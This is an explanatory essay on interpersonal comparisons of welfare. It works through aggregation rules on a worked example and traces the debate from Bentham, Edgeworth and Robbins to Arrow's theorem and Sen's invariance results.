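# Combining People's Interests When the Units of Welfare Are Disputed

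## The problem, shown with three people and two options

Interpersonal comparison of welfare means weighing one individual's gains and losses against another's. It is a subject in ethics, welfare economics and social choice theory, the study of how a group can reach decisions from what its members want or need. Governments make such comparisons when they tax some households to pay for the schooling of others, and parents make them when they cook a dish that one child loves and another hates. Two people's pleasures cannot be laid side by side like sticks to see which is greater, and economists and philosophers have never agreed on a unit for them.

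A small case shows what hangs on this. Someone must choose between options A and B on behalf of Ann, Bo and Cy, whose lives go as follows under each:

| | Ann | Bo | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Option B | 4 | 6 | 7 |

In a move from A to B, Ann loses 6, Bo gains 2, and Cy gains 3. Whether that is an improvement depends on what the numbers mean and how we combine them.

### What the numbers stand for

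Welfare, or well-being, is how well or badly an individual's life or situation goes for that individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the rival theories of it into three families. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is the satisfaction of a person's desires or preferences. Objective list theorists hold that goods such as knowledge and friendship make a life better apart from any pleasure they bring or desires they satisfy. Economists came to favour preferences largely because choices can be observed, while pleasure is hard to measure.

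A utility function assigns numbers to options so that a higher number means better for the individual or, in much of economics, more preferred by them. These two readings can rank options differently, since people sometimes prefer what is bad for them. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, use the numbers as indicators of well-being and do not assume that preferences always match it. On either reading, the numbers are only a representation. Nebel (2023) points out in *Ethics without numbers* that a person's welfare has no unique number, just as a person's mass has none, since the same mass is 70 in kilograms and 70,000 in grams.

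On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers matters, so Ann's 10 and 4 could just as well be 1,000 and 3. A cardinal scale also records how the gaps between her options compare. If a third option gave her 7, it would lie halfway between B and A. Multiplying all her numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them all, still loses no information. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, in the size of the degree and the position of zero, but if one temperature rise is larger than another in Celsius, it is also larger in Fahrenheit.

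Neither kind of scale, by itself, lets us compare Ann's numbers with Bo's. For that, people's scales must have something in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* formally defines three candidates for this common feature.

- **Levels.** A level comparison is a judgement that one individual is better off than another, for instance that Ann under A, at 10, is better off than Bo, at 4.
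- **Units.** A unit comparison is a judgement that one individual's gain is larger than another's gain or loss. In its exact form it gives a ratio: Ann's loss of 6 is three times Bo's gain of 2.
- **A zero point.** This is the welfare level that counts as neither good nor bad. If people share a zero as well as a unit, it makes sense to say that Ann under A is two and a half times as well off as Bo.

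People's welfare levels can be comparable even when their units of welfare are not, and vice versa. Similarly, the finishing order of a race ranks the runners but doesn't show the gaps between them. Two altimeters that both measure in metres but were zeroed at different, unknown heights show which climber has gained more height, but not which one is higher.

### Four ways to combine the numbers

An aggregation rule ranks options overall from the welfare each individual has in them. Write W₁, W₂, …, Wₙ for the welfare of n individuals under some option. The utilitarian sum ranks options by

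W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ.

Option A totals 18 and option B 17, so A comes first.

A prioritarian rule also adds, but it first transforms each person's welfare so that a gain counts for more the worse off the person is. One simple version uses square roots:

√W₁ + √W₂ + … + √Wₙ.

A rise from 4 to 5 then adds 0.24 to the total, while a rise from 9 to 10 adds only 0.16. Option A scores 7.16 and Option B scores 7.10, so the extra weight on Bo and Cy narrows the gap but does not close it.

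Leximin compares welfare levels without adding them up. It lists the levels under each option from lowest to highest, compares the lowest, and moves to the second lowest only if those tie. Option A gives 4, 4, 10 and option B gives 4, 6, 7. The lowest levels tie at 4, so B wins because its second-lowest level is 6 rather than 4. The worst-off person can differ between options. Here, Ann is worst off under B, while Bo and Cy are tied for worst off under A.

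The Nash product multiplies individuals' gains over a fixed baseline:

(W₁ − d₁) × (W₂ − d₂) × … × (Wₙ − dₙ),

where each d is the baseline for that person. With every baseline at 0, A gives 10 × 4 × 4 = 160 and B gives 4 × 6 × 7 = 168, so B comes first.

Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, places these in one family of rules that raise each person's welfare to some power before adding the results. A power of 1 gives the sum and a power of one half gives the square-root rule. The ranking approaches that of the Nash product as the power shrinks towards 0, and that of leximin as the power falls without limit below 0. For Ann, Bo and Cy, the preferred option changes from A to B at a power of about 0.24. Two people who accept all six numbers in the table can therefore still disagree about which option is better, because they differ morally over how much priority the worse off should have, and better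 measurement would not settle that.

### What happens when Bo's scale changes

Now suppose the numbers are in doubt. One adviser thinks Bo feels everything twice as strongly as the table shows, and changes his numbers from 4 and 6 to 8 and 12. Another thinks the table has Bo's gain right but understates his welfare under both options, and adds 5 to each number, which gives 9 and 11. Ann's and Cy's numbers stay the same, and Bo prefers B in every version.

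| Rule | Original numbers | Bo's numbers doubled | 5 added to Bo's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | A (18 to 17) | B (23 to 22) | A (23 to 22) |
| Sum of square roots | A (7.16 to 7.10) | B (8.11 to 7.99) | A (8.16 to 7.96) |
| Leximin | B (second place: 6 to 4) | A (second place: 8 to 7) | A (second place: 9 to 7) |
| Nash product | B (168 to 160) | B (336 to 320) | A (360 to 308) |

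Doubling turns Bo's gain of 2 into a gain of 4, which together with Cy's 3 outweighs Ann's loss of 6. The sum and the square-root rule both switch to B. Leximin switches to A, because under leximin a larger number for Bo means that he is better off and has less of a claim, not that he has more at stake. The second-lowest level under A rises to 8, while the second-lowest under B is now Cy's 7, so leximin chooses A even though Bo prefers B.

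The ranking by product does not change, because the factor of 2 multiplies the product for both options. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) shows the same contrast in a game between self-interested players. The price of anarchy measures how much the players lose as a group when each acts alone. Rescaling one player's utility changes this measure if it is calculated with the sum, but not if it is calculated with the Nash product.

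Adding 5 to Bo's numbers instead affects the product but not the sum. Bo's gain is still 2, so the sum still favours A by 1. The product depends on proportional gains, and Bo's falls from 50 per cent (4 to 6) to 22 per cent (9 to 11). This assumes that Bo's baseline stays at 0. If it also rises by 5, the product does not change. The Nash product therefore avoids the dispute over units only if each person's baseline can be specified.

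The square-root rule gives the same ranking after 5 is added to Bo's numbers, but only because of the particular numbers in this example. If we subtract 3 from everyone's numbers, A gives 7, 1, 1 and B gives 1, 3, 4. The sum still ranks A first and leximin still ranks B first, but the square roots now total 4.65 for A and 4.73 for B, so the square-root rule switches to B. A prioritarian rule of this kind needs a common zero as well as common units and levels. The sum needs only common units, and leximin needs only common levels. Theorems from 1951 to 1980 generalized this pattern.

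The dispute about Bo can be described as a dispute about an exchange rate, the number of units of one individual's welfare that count as equal to one unit of another's. The original table sets this rate at 1, counting one of Bo's units as equal to one of Ann's or Cy's. As the rate rises, the square-root rule switches to B at about 1.32, the sum switches to B at 1.5, and leximin switches to A just above 1.75. Between 1.5 and 1.75, all four rules choose B. So a decision-maker does not always need to know the exact rate, or even to choose a rule. But two advisers who both use the sum, and who agree about every preference that Ann, Bo and Cy have, will recommend different options if one sets the rate at 1 and the other at 2.

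Leximin is sensitive to small changes in welfare. If Ann's welfare under B falls from 4 to 3.99, the tie at the bottom disappears and A wins, whatever happens to Bo and Cy. Of the conditions that Blackorby and Bossert set for a rule, leximin fails only continuity, the requirement that small changes in welfare should not cause large changes in the ranking. That is a serious failing for anyone who measures welfare with some error.

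The numbers can also change when nobody's welfare does. *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice* (Morreau and Weymark, 2016) describes two people whose welfare is 40 and 70 under one option and 50 each under another. Everyone's welfare then falls by half, to 20 and 35 under the first option and 25 each under the second. If the unit of measurement is then halved, the original figures return, although both people are still as badly off as they were after the fall. A planner might reasonably follow the sum in good times and protect the worst-off person in bad ones. She would then want the first option before the fall and the second after it, but she could not tell from the figures alone which situation she faced. Doubling Bo's numbers matters only if it corrects his place on a scale that he shares with Ann and Cy. If it merely records his welfare in smaller units, the right response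 is to convert the numbers back.

### Meaning, knowledge and moral relevance

People who say that no one can compare Ann's welfare with Bo's may mean that the comparison is meaningless, that nobody could know the answer, or that the answer should not decide the choice.

The objection about meaning is that no fact makes one exchange rate right and another wrong. *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) distinguishes this from a lack of evidence. Imagine two people who make the same choices, have the same facial expressions and show the same brain activity. All this evidence fits the hypothesis that one of them feels everything a thousand times more strongly just as well as it fits the more natural conclusion that they feel the same. In List's terms, the evidence underdetermines the comparison. The comparison is indeterminate only if there is also no fact about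 how the strength of their feelings compares. That is a claim about what exists, and no experiment on Bo could establish it.

List himself holds that comparisons are still possible. We can assume a fixed link between outward signs and utility, or give certain states the same moral significance in everyone's life, much as translators rely on settled conventions when the evidence allows several translations. This answers the objection that comparisons are impossible, but it gives a sceptic about meaning little reason to concede. The sceptic objects that the comparisons rest on something other than fact, and List agrees that they are not purely empirical.

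The strength of the objection depends on the theory of welfare. Comparisons of pleasure are the hardest to defend, because only the person who has a pleasure can observe it. Years of schooling or access to a doctor are much easier to compare, but using them requires a further argument that welfare consists in these things. For preferences, Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for a common unit in something outside all the people concerned. In their simplest case, it is a good for which t extra units raise everyone's utility by exactly t. They do not claim that this measures what anyone feels. They also show that several such units can fit the same preferences and lead to different utilitarian rankings, so even if we knew everything about what Ann, Bo and Cy prefer, we might still have to choose the unit on other grounds.

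Doubts about knowledge are more modest and vary with the case. Moulin notes that the distance from a person's home to a new public facility is an objective fact, and so, largely, is the amount of a vitamin a person needs, but a taste for cake or art has no common scale. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) discusses the difficulty for electricity grids, where operators must share out cuts in power generation. Treating a unit of utility as equally significant for everyone is hard to justify for small household producers unless someone first works out what energy is worth to each of them. Rough knowledge can still be enough. List gives the example of a cook who, without a precise exchange rate, drops Marmite pâté from the menu because one guest finds it revolting and another would only mildly miss it. Under the sum, the choice between A and B likewise requires only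 a judgement about whether Bo's rate is above or below 1.5.

Even if the facts are clear, their relevance can be disputed. Suppose that Bo's welfare depends on caviar, while Cy is content with cheap food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar case to ask whether it is fair to equate the two when each has what he most wants, given how much more Bo's satisfaction costs. Incomes are easy to compare, but they too may not be what matters. Nebel points out that a person can consistently believe that welfare levels are comparable and accept a rule that treats such comparisons as morally irrelevant. Similarly, someone could accept an exchange rate on which Bo feels everything twice as strongly as Ann, and still refuse to count his gains double, on the ground that a person's claim on others should not grow with the strength of his feelings.

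## 1879 to 1939: a natural unit of pleasure is proposed and then rejected

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, is traditionally credited with the maxim that everybody counts for one and nobody for more than one. The wording comes from John Stuart Mill, who quoted it as Bentham's in 1861. Guidi, in *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one*, reports that the only similar wording in Bentham's own works appears in a book on judicial evidence that the young Mill had edited. The maxim could mean that every person has an equal claim, or that equal amounts of happiness matter equally, whoever has them. Mill meant the second, as did Bentham, who wrote around 1789 that a greater happiness is worth more in proportion to its size. Applying the maxim in that sense requires some way of telling whether one person's happiness is as large as another's.

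Bentham got round the difficulty by presuming that everyone is capable of the same amount of happiness. We cannot determine how people differ in this respect, he wrote, and the presumption will be at least as close to the truth as any other general supposition. He also held that each addition to a person's wealth brings less happiness than the one before, so the more equally people share a given stock of wealth, the greater their total happiness. Bentham still put security of property ahead of equality, because taking wealth away causes disappointment and alarm and discourages work. The argument for equal shares fails if people's capacities for happiness differ, and the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth thought that they did.

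### Edgeworth's unit

Edgeworth took his unit from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. In the 1830s Ernst Weber found that the smallest increase in weight a person can reliably detect, now called the just noticeable difference, is roughly proportional to the starting weight. A person who needs 2 extra grams to notice a change from 100 grams will need about 20 to notice a change from 1,000. Gustav Fechner, who founded psychophysics, treated every just noticeable difference as an equal step in sensation. He could then measure how strong a sensation was by counting the steps up from the point where it first appeared.

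In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), Edgeworth extended this method from sensations to pleasures, and from one person to everybody. He wrote that "just-perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." Suppose a walk lies 6 just-perceivable steps above zero for each person who takes it, and a concert lies 18 steps above zero for someone else. An hour of the concert for one listener is then worth an hour's walk for three people, or three hours' walk for one. Total happiness is the sum of the steps over all people and all moments.

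Edgeworth did not think he had proved this. He offered the principle as a practical one and compared it to the conclusions of probability theory, which people act on even if they doubt that belief can be put into numbers. In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), according to Guidi, he called it a first principle incapable of proof. He also rewrote Bentham's maxim that everybody counts for one, making the unit "every just perceivable increment of pleasure" instead of the person. Someone who experiences three times as many increments therefore counts three times as much.

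### From equal units to unequal shares

Edgeworth defined one person as having a greater capacity for happiness than another if she gets more pleasure from any given amount of means (chiefly wealth) and also more from each addition to it. He imagined sharing out a fixed stock of wealth in small portions, once everyone had enough to reach the zero point of happiness. The first portion goes to someone in the most capable class, who gets the most pleasure from it. The next goes to another member of that class, because a second portion would give the first recipient less pleasure. This continues until the most capable have so much that a further portion would give more pleasure to someone in the class below. People of equal capacity end up with equal shares, and the more capable end up with larger ones.

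Baccini (2025), in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, sets out the formula behind this reasoning, from a book that Edgeworth published in 1877. A person's pleasure is

k × (f(y) − f(β)),

where y is the amount of stimulus the person receives, β is the threshold below which there is no pleasure, k is the person's capacity, and f is a function that rises more and more slowly. If f is a logarithm, as in Fechner's law, total pleasure is greatest when shares are proportional to capacities. Two people with capacities of 2 and 1 who divide 90 units of means should then receive 60 and 30. If their thresholds are the same, the first ends up with more than twice the pleasure of the second, since she has both the larger capacity and the larger share.

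Edgeworth allowed that shares should approach equality in a famine, because no quantity of refined pleasure can make up for extreme privation. But he also argued that those most capable of work should do so much more of it that they suffer more fatigue than others, and that the most advanced should get the most from education. Guidi reports that by 1881 Edgeworth was arguing that classes below a certain capacity should ideally have no children, and that extra votes might go to people with a greater capacity for happiness.

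The unit alone supports none of this. Edgeworth also needed to know who had the greater capacity for pleasure, and he had no measurements. He relied on the idea that it rises with a being's place in the scale of evolution, and he admitted that some applications rested on "supposed, rather than ascertained, differences". Nobody had counted the steps of a labourer and a gentleman, and the count might have favoured the labourer. Baccini argues that Edgeworth's case was persuasive partly because of the order of his examples. He began with Mr Pongo, a famous gorilla whom few of his readers would have counted as a person's equal, and then applied the same kind of weighting to human races, sexes and classes, which made existing hierarchies look like scientific results.

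Bentham and Edgeworth both wanted to maximize total pleasure, and neither could measure how much pleasure different people were capable of. They reached opposite conclusions about distribution because they guessed differently about that capacity. Better measurement could have settled their disagreement, but it would not have shown that people who get more pleasure from resources should receive more of them. Robert Nozick later took this implication of the rule to its extreme with his "utility monster".

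### Jevons and Robbins on other minds

William Stanley Jevons, an English economist and a friend of Edgeworth, had denied in 1871 that anyone could weigh one person's feelings against another's. He argued that a motive competes only with other motives in the same mind. Yee (2024), in *Edgeworth's mathematization of social well-being*, quotes Jevons's comparison of feelings with gravity. Jevons wrote that we can measure gravity only through its effects, such as the swing of a pendulum, and can likewise estimate feelings only through people's decisions.

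The comparison works well within one life. If Ann takes tea when she could have had coffee, her choice suggests she expects to enjoy tea more. But her choices don't show how her enjoyment of tea compares with Bo's. If she gives Bo the last cup, that may only show how much she cares about him. Edgeworth kept Jevons's two dimensions of utility, intensity and duration, and added a third that Jevons's argument excludes, the number of people. Henry Sidgwick, the utilitarian philosopher whose work Edgeworth had built on, doubted even the comparison of one pleasure with another. Yee notes that Sidgwick thought experience could not verify it.

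In *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) used these doubts to challenge an argument that most English economists then accepted. They reasoned that a person values an additional pound less as her income rises, so a pound is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, and moving it from rich to poor increases total utility. Robbins accepted the premise as a claim about a single person, but he thought it did not support the conclusion, which compares two people.

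Robbins explained the difference with two disputes. If you and I disagree about whether A prefers one good to another, we can ask A, or offer A the choice and watch. If we disagree instead about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, we can ask them both, but each may insist that his own satisfaction is greater. A blood test would not measure satisfaction, and neither can look into the other's mind. If a member of a high caste claimed to get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as people of a lower caste, Robbins wrote, "we could not refute him", though we could not show that he was right either.

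That is Edgeworth's argument with a factor of ten added, so Robbins's criticism counts against both the claim that some classes feel more and the claim that everyone feels alike. Robbins did not believe that people were equally capable of satisfaction. He wrote that being told he was no more capable of it than his neighbour filled him with "unutterable fury", but he was quite willing to accept equal capacity as a convenient assumption.

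Robbins denied that such assumptions had any scientific standing, but he thought a policy that treats people as equally capable of satisfaction could still be justified by its general convenience or by ultimate standards of value. In the preface to the second edition (1935) he repeated that comparing different people's satisfactions involves judgements of value, and he complained that critics thought he wanted economists to keep quiet about ethics. He pointed out that botanists may have views on the layout of gardens, even though botany is not aesthetics. He also saw no objection to calculating national income and the like, provided that economists knew which of their assumptions were conventions. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938), a reply to the economist Roy Harrod, he set out to show "how very slender" the practical implications of their differences were. An article in Mises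 Wire observes that he did not dismiss comparisons as meaningless in that paper, although that view is often attributed to him.

Robbins moved from the claim that nobody can test a comparison of people's satisfaction to the claim that the comparison is a value judgement. List's distinction between missing evidence and missing facts shows why this does not follow, since a comparison that nobody can test may still be true or false. Robbins allowed for this when he wrote that the assumptions could never be verified "whether they are true or false". His point is stronger when applied to governments, because a government is making a value judgement if it knows it is guessing and assumes that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction because any other guess would be divisive or unfair.

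### The compensation test

Economists who accepted Robbins's criticism still wanted to recommend policies. They could favor a change that benefits some people and harms nobody without comparing people's welfare, but few policies are like that. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, two economists working in Britain, each proposed a test for the rest. A change passes Kaldor's test if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off. It passes Hicks's test if the losers could not afford to bribe the winners to give it up. Neither test requires anyone to pay. Kaldor regarded whether to compensate the losers as a political question, on which an economist had no special authority.

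Ng, an economist who defends summing gains and losses in money, gives the example of a project that leaves the rich $8 million better off and the poor $5 million worse off. The rich could pay the poor $6 million and still gain $2 million, so the project passes Kaldor's test. If they do pay, everyone gains and we can approve the result without comparing anybody's welfare, but then we didn't need a test of hypothetical payments. If they don't pay, the poor have lost $5 million, and the fact that they could have been compensated doesn't answer their complaint that they weren't. Calling the project an improvement anyway means counting a dollar to the rich as much as a dollar to the poor, which is an exchange rate even if nobody has argued for it.

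Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change can pass Kaldor's version of the test and that, once the change has been made, reversing it can pass too. This can happen because what people could pay, and what they would accept, depends on who is rich, and the change itself can alter who is rich.

Ng concedes that the poor in his example may lose more utility than the rich gain. He argues that governments should still count a dollar as a dollar in each project and pursue equality through general taxes and subsidies. For instance, after this project, a $7 million tax on the rich could fund a $6 million subsidy for the poor, with $1 million lost in the transfer, and both groups would end up $1 million ahead. He argues that favouring the poor in every project would weaken the incentive to earn just as such taxes do, and would also waste good projects. This is a serious argument about where to redistribute,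 but it works for the poor only if the taxes and subsidies follow. Ng also accepts that somebody still has to compare people's utilities when deciding how progressive the tax system should be.

### Noticeable differences as weights

Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, describe two economics professors who both want the one reserved parking space beside their building. Frank uses a wheelchair and Ted can walk. If Ted is much richer, he may outbid Frank, even though most people would agree that Frank needs the space more. The paper shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of utilities in which each person's weight is his wealth. They propose returning to Edgeworth's weights. Three steps on the way to the department are an obstacle for Frank, while Ted may not notice them.

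They start from the fact, left out of economics textbooks, that most people cannot tell a cup of coffee with no sugar from a cup with one grain, or one grain from two, and so on, yet can tell no sugar from a spoonful. To represent such a person, we need a utility function u and a threshold δ, the just noticeable difference in utility. She prefers one option to another only if its utility is higher by more than δ. Rescaling u and δ together does not change the number of δ-sized steps between two options. That number therefore measures how far apart the options are for her, and we can in principle find it by observing her choices.

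To get from one person to many, Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, use a condition that they call Consistency. Suppose that only Ann's goods change and everyone else's stay exactly as they were. Society should then prefer the change if Ann prefers it, and should not prefer it if she cannot tell the difference. Society has a threshold of its own, δ₀. If Ann's utility rises by exactly one of her thresholds, society's utility must rise by exactly one of society's. With a smaller rise, society would overlook some changes that Ann notices, and with a larger one it would react to changes that she does not. The same holds for Bo, however well off Ann already is. Since every step adds the same amount wherever it occurs, social utility must be

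c + (δ₀/δ₁)u₁ + (δ₀/δ₂)u₂ + … + (δ₀/δₙ)uₙ,

where c is a constant. The formula holds exactly for allocations that lie a whole number of steps apart for each person. Each person's weight is the inverse of her just noticeable difference, so a person with finer thresholds has a larger weight.

The theorem answers the complaint that choices contain no information for building a common unit, but it does not show that one of Ann's steps is worth the same as one of Bo's. That equality comes from the second half of Consistency, which requires society to be no more sensitive than the person affected. Argenziano and Gilboa show that if we keep only the first half, we can give people many different weights or use a rule that is not a sum. Robbins could have accepted the number of steps as a scientific finding and still called their equal value a convention.

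Ng had derived the same rule in 1975 from the condition that society should prefer an option if at least half of the population noticeably prefer it and nobody noticeably prefers the other. He called the result an unweighted sum because he measured everyone's utility in noticeable steps, and he points out that the two results differ only in this choice of scale. He also notes a limit of Consistency. If Bo dislikes Ann's smoking, his welfare can fall while his own goods stay the same, so society should not simply adopt Ann's preference. Ng would hold other people's utility fixed instead of their goods, but choices over private goods would then no longer supply all the information needed. Even where they do in principle, he thinks ordinary market data are too coarse and some experiments would be necessary.

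### Forty steps against ten

Suppose Dina and Emil are to share two bottles of wine, one fine and one plain, and both prefer the fine one. Dina, a connoisseur, can distinguish 40 steps of quality between the two bottles, and Emil can distinguish 10. If each person's utility is 0 for the plain bottle and 1 for the fine one, Dina's just noticeable difference is 1/40 and Emil's is 1/10, which gives them weights of 40 and 10. The weighted sum is 40 if Dina gets the fine bottle and 10 if Emil does. The rule therefore gives it to Dina, and would do so unless each of Emil's steps were worth more than four of hers.

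Dina may notice smaller differences in pleasure than Emil does, so her 40 steps could add up to less pleasure than his 10. In the same way, 40 marks on a ruler divided into millimetres cover 4 centimetres, while 10 marks on a ruler divided into centimetres cover 10. Her steps could be slight refinements in a mild pleasure, and his could be large improvements in an evening he has looked forward to for months. Counting the steps can't tell us whether this is so, because the counts would be the same either way.

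Later psychology gives this objection some support. Fechner assumed that every noticeable step adds an equal amount of sensation. Argenziano and Gilboa mention in a footnote that Weber's law is probably still the best first approximation to what people can tell apart, but that researchers now prefer Stevens's power law for how strong a stimulus feels. So even for one person and one sense, equally noticeable steps need not feel equally large, and the assumption that they do is even harder to defend when comparing two people.

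A defender can reply that Edgeworth's unit was a noticeable increase in pleasure, which is different from being able to tell two wines apart. If Dina can taste a difference but does not care about it, it should not count as a step. This removes the worst cases, though a preference can be reliable and still weak. Someone may pick the same shade of white paint every time but hardly mind which one goes on the wall. Thresholds can also change when welfare does not. Argenziano and Gilboa remark that a person who wants as little sugar as possible could use a kitchen scale to detect differences she cannot taste. If we counted the steps she can distinguish with the scale, her interests would get more weight, although her coffee would taste the same as before.

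Argenziano and Gilboa discuss the wine case and agree that giving the fine bottle to the connoisseur seems unfair. They attribute this to the fact that taste can be learned. Dina may have acquired hers by being rich enough to practise, and Emil could acquire it too. In their two-period model, giving Emil some of the good wine early can increase the sum, because he will then notice more steps later. That is a good reason to educate Emil if he has many years of drinking ahead of him. If he is old or has a poor sense of smell, the sum is still higher if Dina gets the fine bottle, however much Emil would have enjoyed it.

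## 1951 to 1980: Arrow's impossibility and what each kind of comparison allows

After Robbins's criticism, the only evidence economists could still use freely was each person's own ranking of the options. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether a society could derive an overall ranking from these rankings alone. He proved that no method can meet four conditions that each look modest on their own. In 1970 the Indian economist Amartya Sen put Arrow's problem into a wider framework, and over the next decade he and others worked out which aggregation rules each kind of comparison allows.

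### Arrow's theorem

Suppose Ann ranks three options in the order x, y, z; Bo ranks them y, z, x; and Cy ranks them z, x, y. Ann and Cy outvote Bo on x against y, Ann and Bo outvote Cy on y against z, and Bo and Cy outvote Ann on z against x. Majority voting therefore puts x above y, y above z, and z above x, which is not a ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, credits Arrow with moving from such examples to a test that covers whole classes of methods.

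The notation x Rᵢ y means that person i finds x at least as good as y, and x Pᵢ y means that she strictly prefers x. Arrow's method is a function f that turns everyone's rankings into a social ranking R = f(R₁, …, Rₙ), and P is society's strict preference. There are at least three options and a finite number of people, and R must be complete and free of cycles. Arrow imposes the following conditions.

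- **Unrestricted domain.** f produces a social ranking for every possible list of individual rankings.
- **Pareto.** If x Pᵢ y for every person i, then x P y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If two lists of individual rankings agree, person by person, on how x compares with y, then the two social rankings agree on x and y as well. Nobody's opinion of a third option makes a difference.
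- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no person i such that, for every x and y, x Pᵢ y guarantees x P y whatever everyone else prefers.

The theorem is that no f satisfies all four. Majority voting, for example, fails unrestricted domain, because it produces no ranking in Condorcet's case.

The proof concerns groups that always get their way. Suppose a group gets its way on x over y when everyone else prefers y. Now let its members rank x first, y second and z third, while everyone else ranks y above both x and z. Society still ranks x above y, because by independence z doesn't affect that ranking, and it ranks y above z, because everyone does. So it must rank x above z. The others may rank x and z either way, so by independence the group gets its way on x over z whatever they prefer. Similar steps with other options show that it gets its way on every pair.

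The Pareto condition gives this power to the group of all people. We can split any group of two or more people that has it into two parts, giving one part Ann's ranking (x, y, z), the other Cy's (z, x, y), and everyone outside the group Bo's (y, z, x). Both parts prefer x to y, so society does too. If society also ranks x above z, the part with Ann's ranking gets its way against everyone else. If not, society ranks z at least as high as x, and x above y, so it ranks z above y, which only the part with Cy's ranking prefers. Either way, a smaller group gets its way on one pair, and therefore on all of them. We can go on splitting until the group has a single member, who is a dictator.

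Arrow's f takes as input only each person's ranking of the options. If Ann prefers x and Bo prefers y, that input is the same whether Ann would lose her home and Bo a biscuit, or the reverse.

### Sen's tables of numbers

Sen replaced the list of rankings with a table of numbers, in which u(x, i) is the welfare of person i under option x, as in the table for Ann, Bo and Cy under options A and B. He defined a rule as a function that takes the whole table and returns a ranking of the options, R = f(u). Arrow's conditions can be restated for these rules almost word for word, and they no longer conflict if a rule may use the numbers in any way, since the utilitarian sum satisfies them all.

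However, the numbers may imply more than anyone knows about people's welfare, so Sen represented each assumption about comparability by a set of permitted rescalings. If a permitted rescaling turns one table into another, the two tables record the same facts, and the rule must rank the options the same way for both, a requirement economists call invariance. If people's welfare is not comparable at all, we may double Bo's numbers and leave Ann's alone, and the ranking must not change. If people share a unit, we may double Bo's numbers only if we double everyone else's. If we permit more rescalings, we treat less of the table as information, so fewer rules satisfy invariance.

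Arrow's own setting permits the most ways of transforming the welfare numbers. Each person's numbers can be transformed by any increasing function, and the function can differ from person to person, so only the order of each person's options is preserved. Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility still holds when each person's welfare is measured on her own cardinal scale, so that the gaps between her options count too.

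This is because independence allows a rule comparing A with B to use only each person's numbers for those two options. Two numbers give only one gap, so there is no other gap to compare it with. An ordinal scale lets us replace Ann's 10 and 4 with 1,000 and 3. A cardinal scale does too, since multiplying by 166.17 and subtracting 661.67 gives the same result to within rounding. For any single pair of options, cardinal numbers without comparisons between people are therefore no better than rankings, and Arrow's theorem still applies. A rule could use a third option to fix Ann's scale from her gaps, but it would then violate independence.

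### Why only the welfare numbers count

A decision-maker may want to consider more than welfare, such as whether an option keeps or breaks a promise. Unrestricted domain, independence, and Pareto indifference together exclude any such consideration, except through its effect on people's welfare. Pareto indifference requires that two options be equally good if every person is equally well off under both.

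Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) set out the proof in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*. Suppose that in one table x gives Ann, Bo and Cy 10, 4 and 4, and y gives them 4, 6 and 7. In a second table, two different options, z and w, give them the same two lists of numbers, respectively. Unrestricted domain allows a third table in which x and z both give 10, 4 and 4, while y and w both give 4, 6 and 7. In this third table, Pareto indifference makes x tie with z and y tie with w, so society must rank z against w exactly as it ranks x against y. By independence, society ranks x against y the same way in the first table, and z against w the same way in the second. The rule therefore amounts to a single ranking of lists of welfare numbers, regardless of which options produce them.

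Pareto indifference is the condition most open to question. Blackorby and colleagues find it attractive only if the numbers measure everything of value to people, including autonomy and good relationships. Someone who thinks a broken promise is bad even when it makes nobody's life worse will reject it.

Arrow's Pareto condition applies only when everybody strictly prefers the same option, so it does not imply Pareto indifference. Kevin Roberts claimed in 1980 that it does nearly as well as Pareto indifference if we add a continuity condition. He concluded that some function of the welfare numbers then always gives a better option a higher value whenever the values differ, and other considerations can only break ties. In *Roberts' Weak Welfarism Theorem* (1996), Hammond constructed a two-person rule that meets Roberts's conditions but violates his conclusion, because the rule's value jumps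 at a single point. A stronger continuity condition repairs the theorem, except where welfare has a natural zero and can be positive or negative.

### The rule that each assumption leaves

The invariance requirements single out particular rules only in combination with further conditions, most of them moral.

- **Strong Pareto.** An option that is better for someone and worse for nobody is better.
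- **Anonymity.** Exchanging two people's welfare numbers leaves an option exactly as good as before.
- **Separability.** People who are equally well off under both options have no influence on how the two compare, however well or badly off they are.
- **Continuity.** Small changes in welfare do not cause large changes in the ranking.
- **Minimal equity.** The rule is not leximax, the mirror image of leximin, which always sides with the best-off person affected.
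- **Transfer.** Moving some welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement, provided that the giver does not end up below the receiver.

In the table, W is a person's welfare, a is an added constant, and b is a positive multiplier. A subscript i means the constant may differ from person to person. Every row also assumes unrestricted domain and independence, and the rows that list both separability and continuity assume at least three people.

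| What is comparable | Permitted rescalings | Further conditions | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the order of each person's options | A separate increasing function for each person | Pareto | Dictatorship |
| Gaps within each life | aᵢ + bᵢWᵢ | Pareto | Dictatorship |
| Units between people | aᵢ + bWᵢ | Strong Pareto, anonymity | Utilitarian sum |
| Levels between people | One increasing function for everyone | Strong Pareto, anonymity, separability, minimal equity | Leximin |
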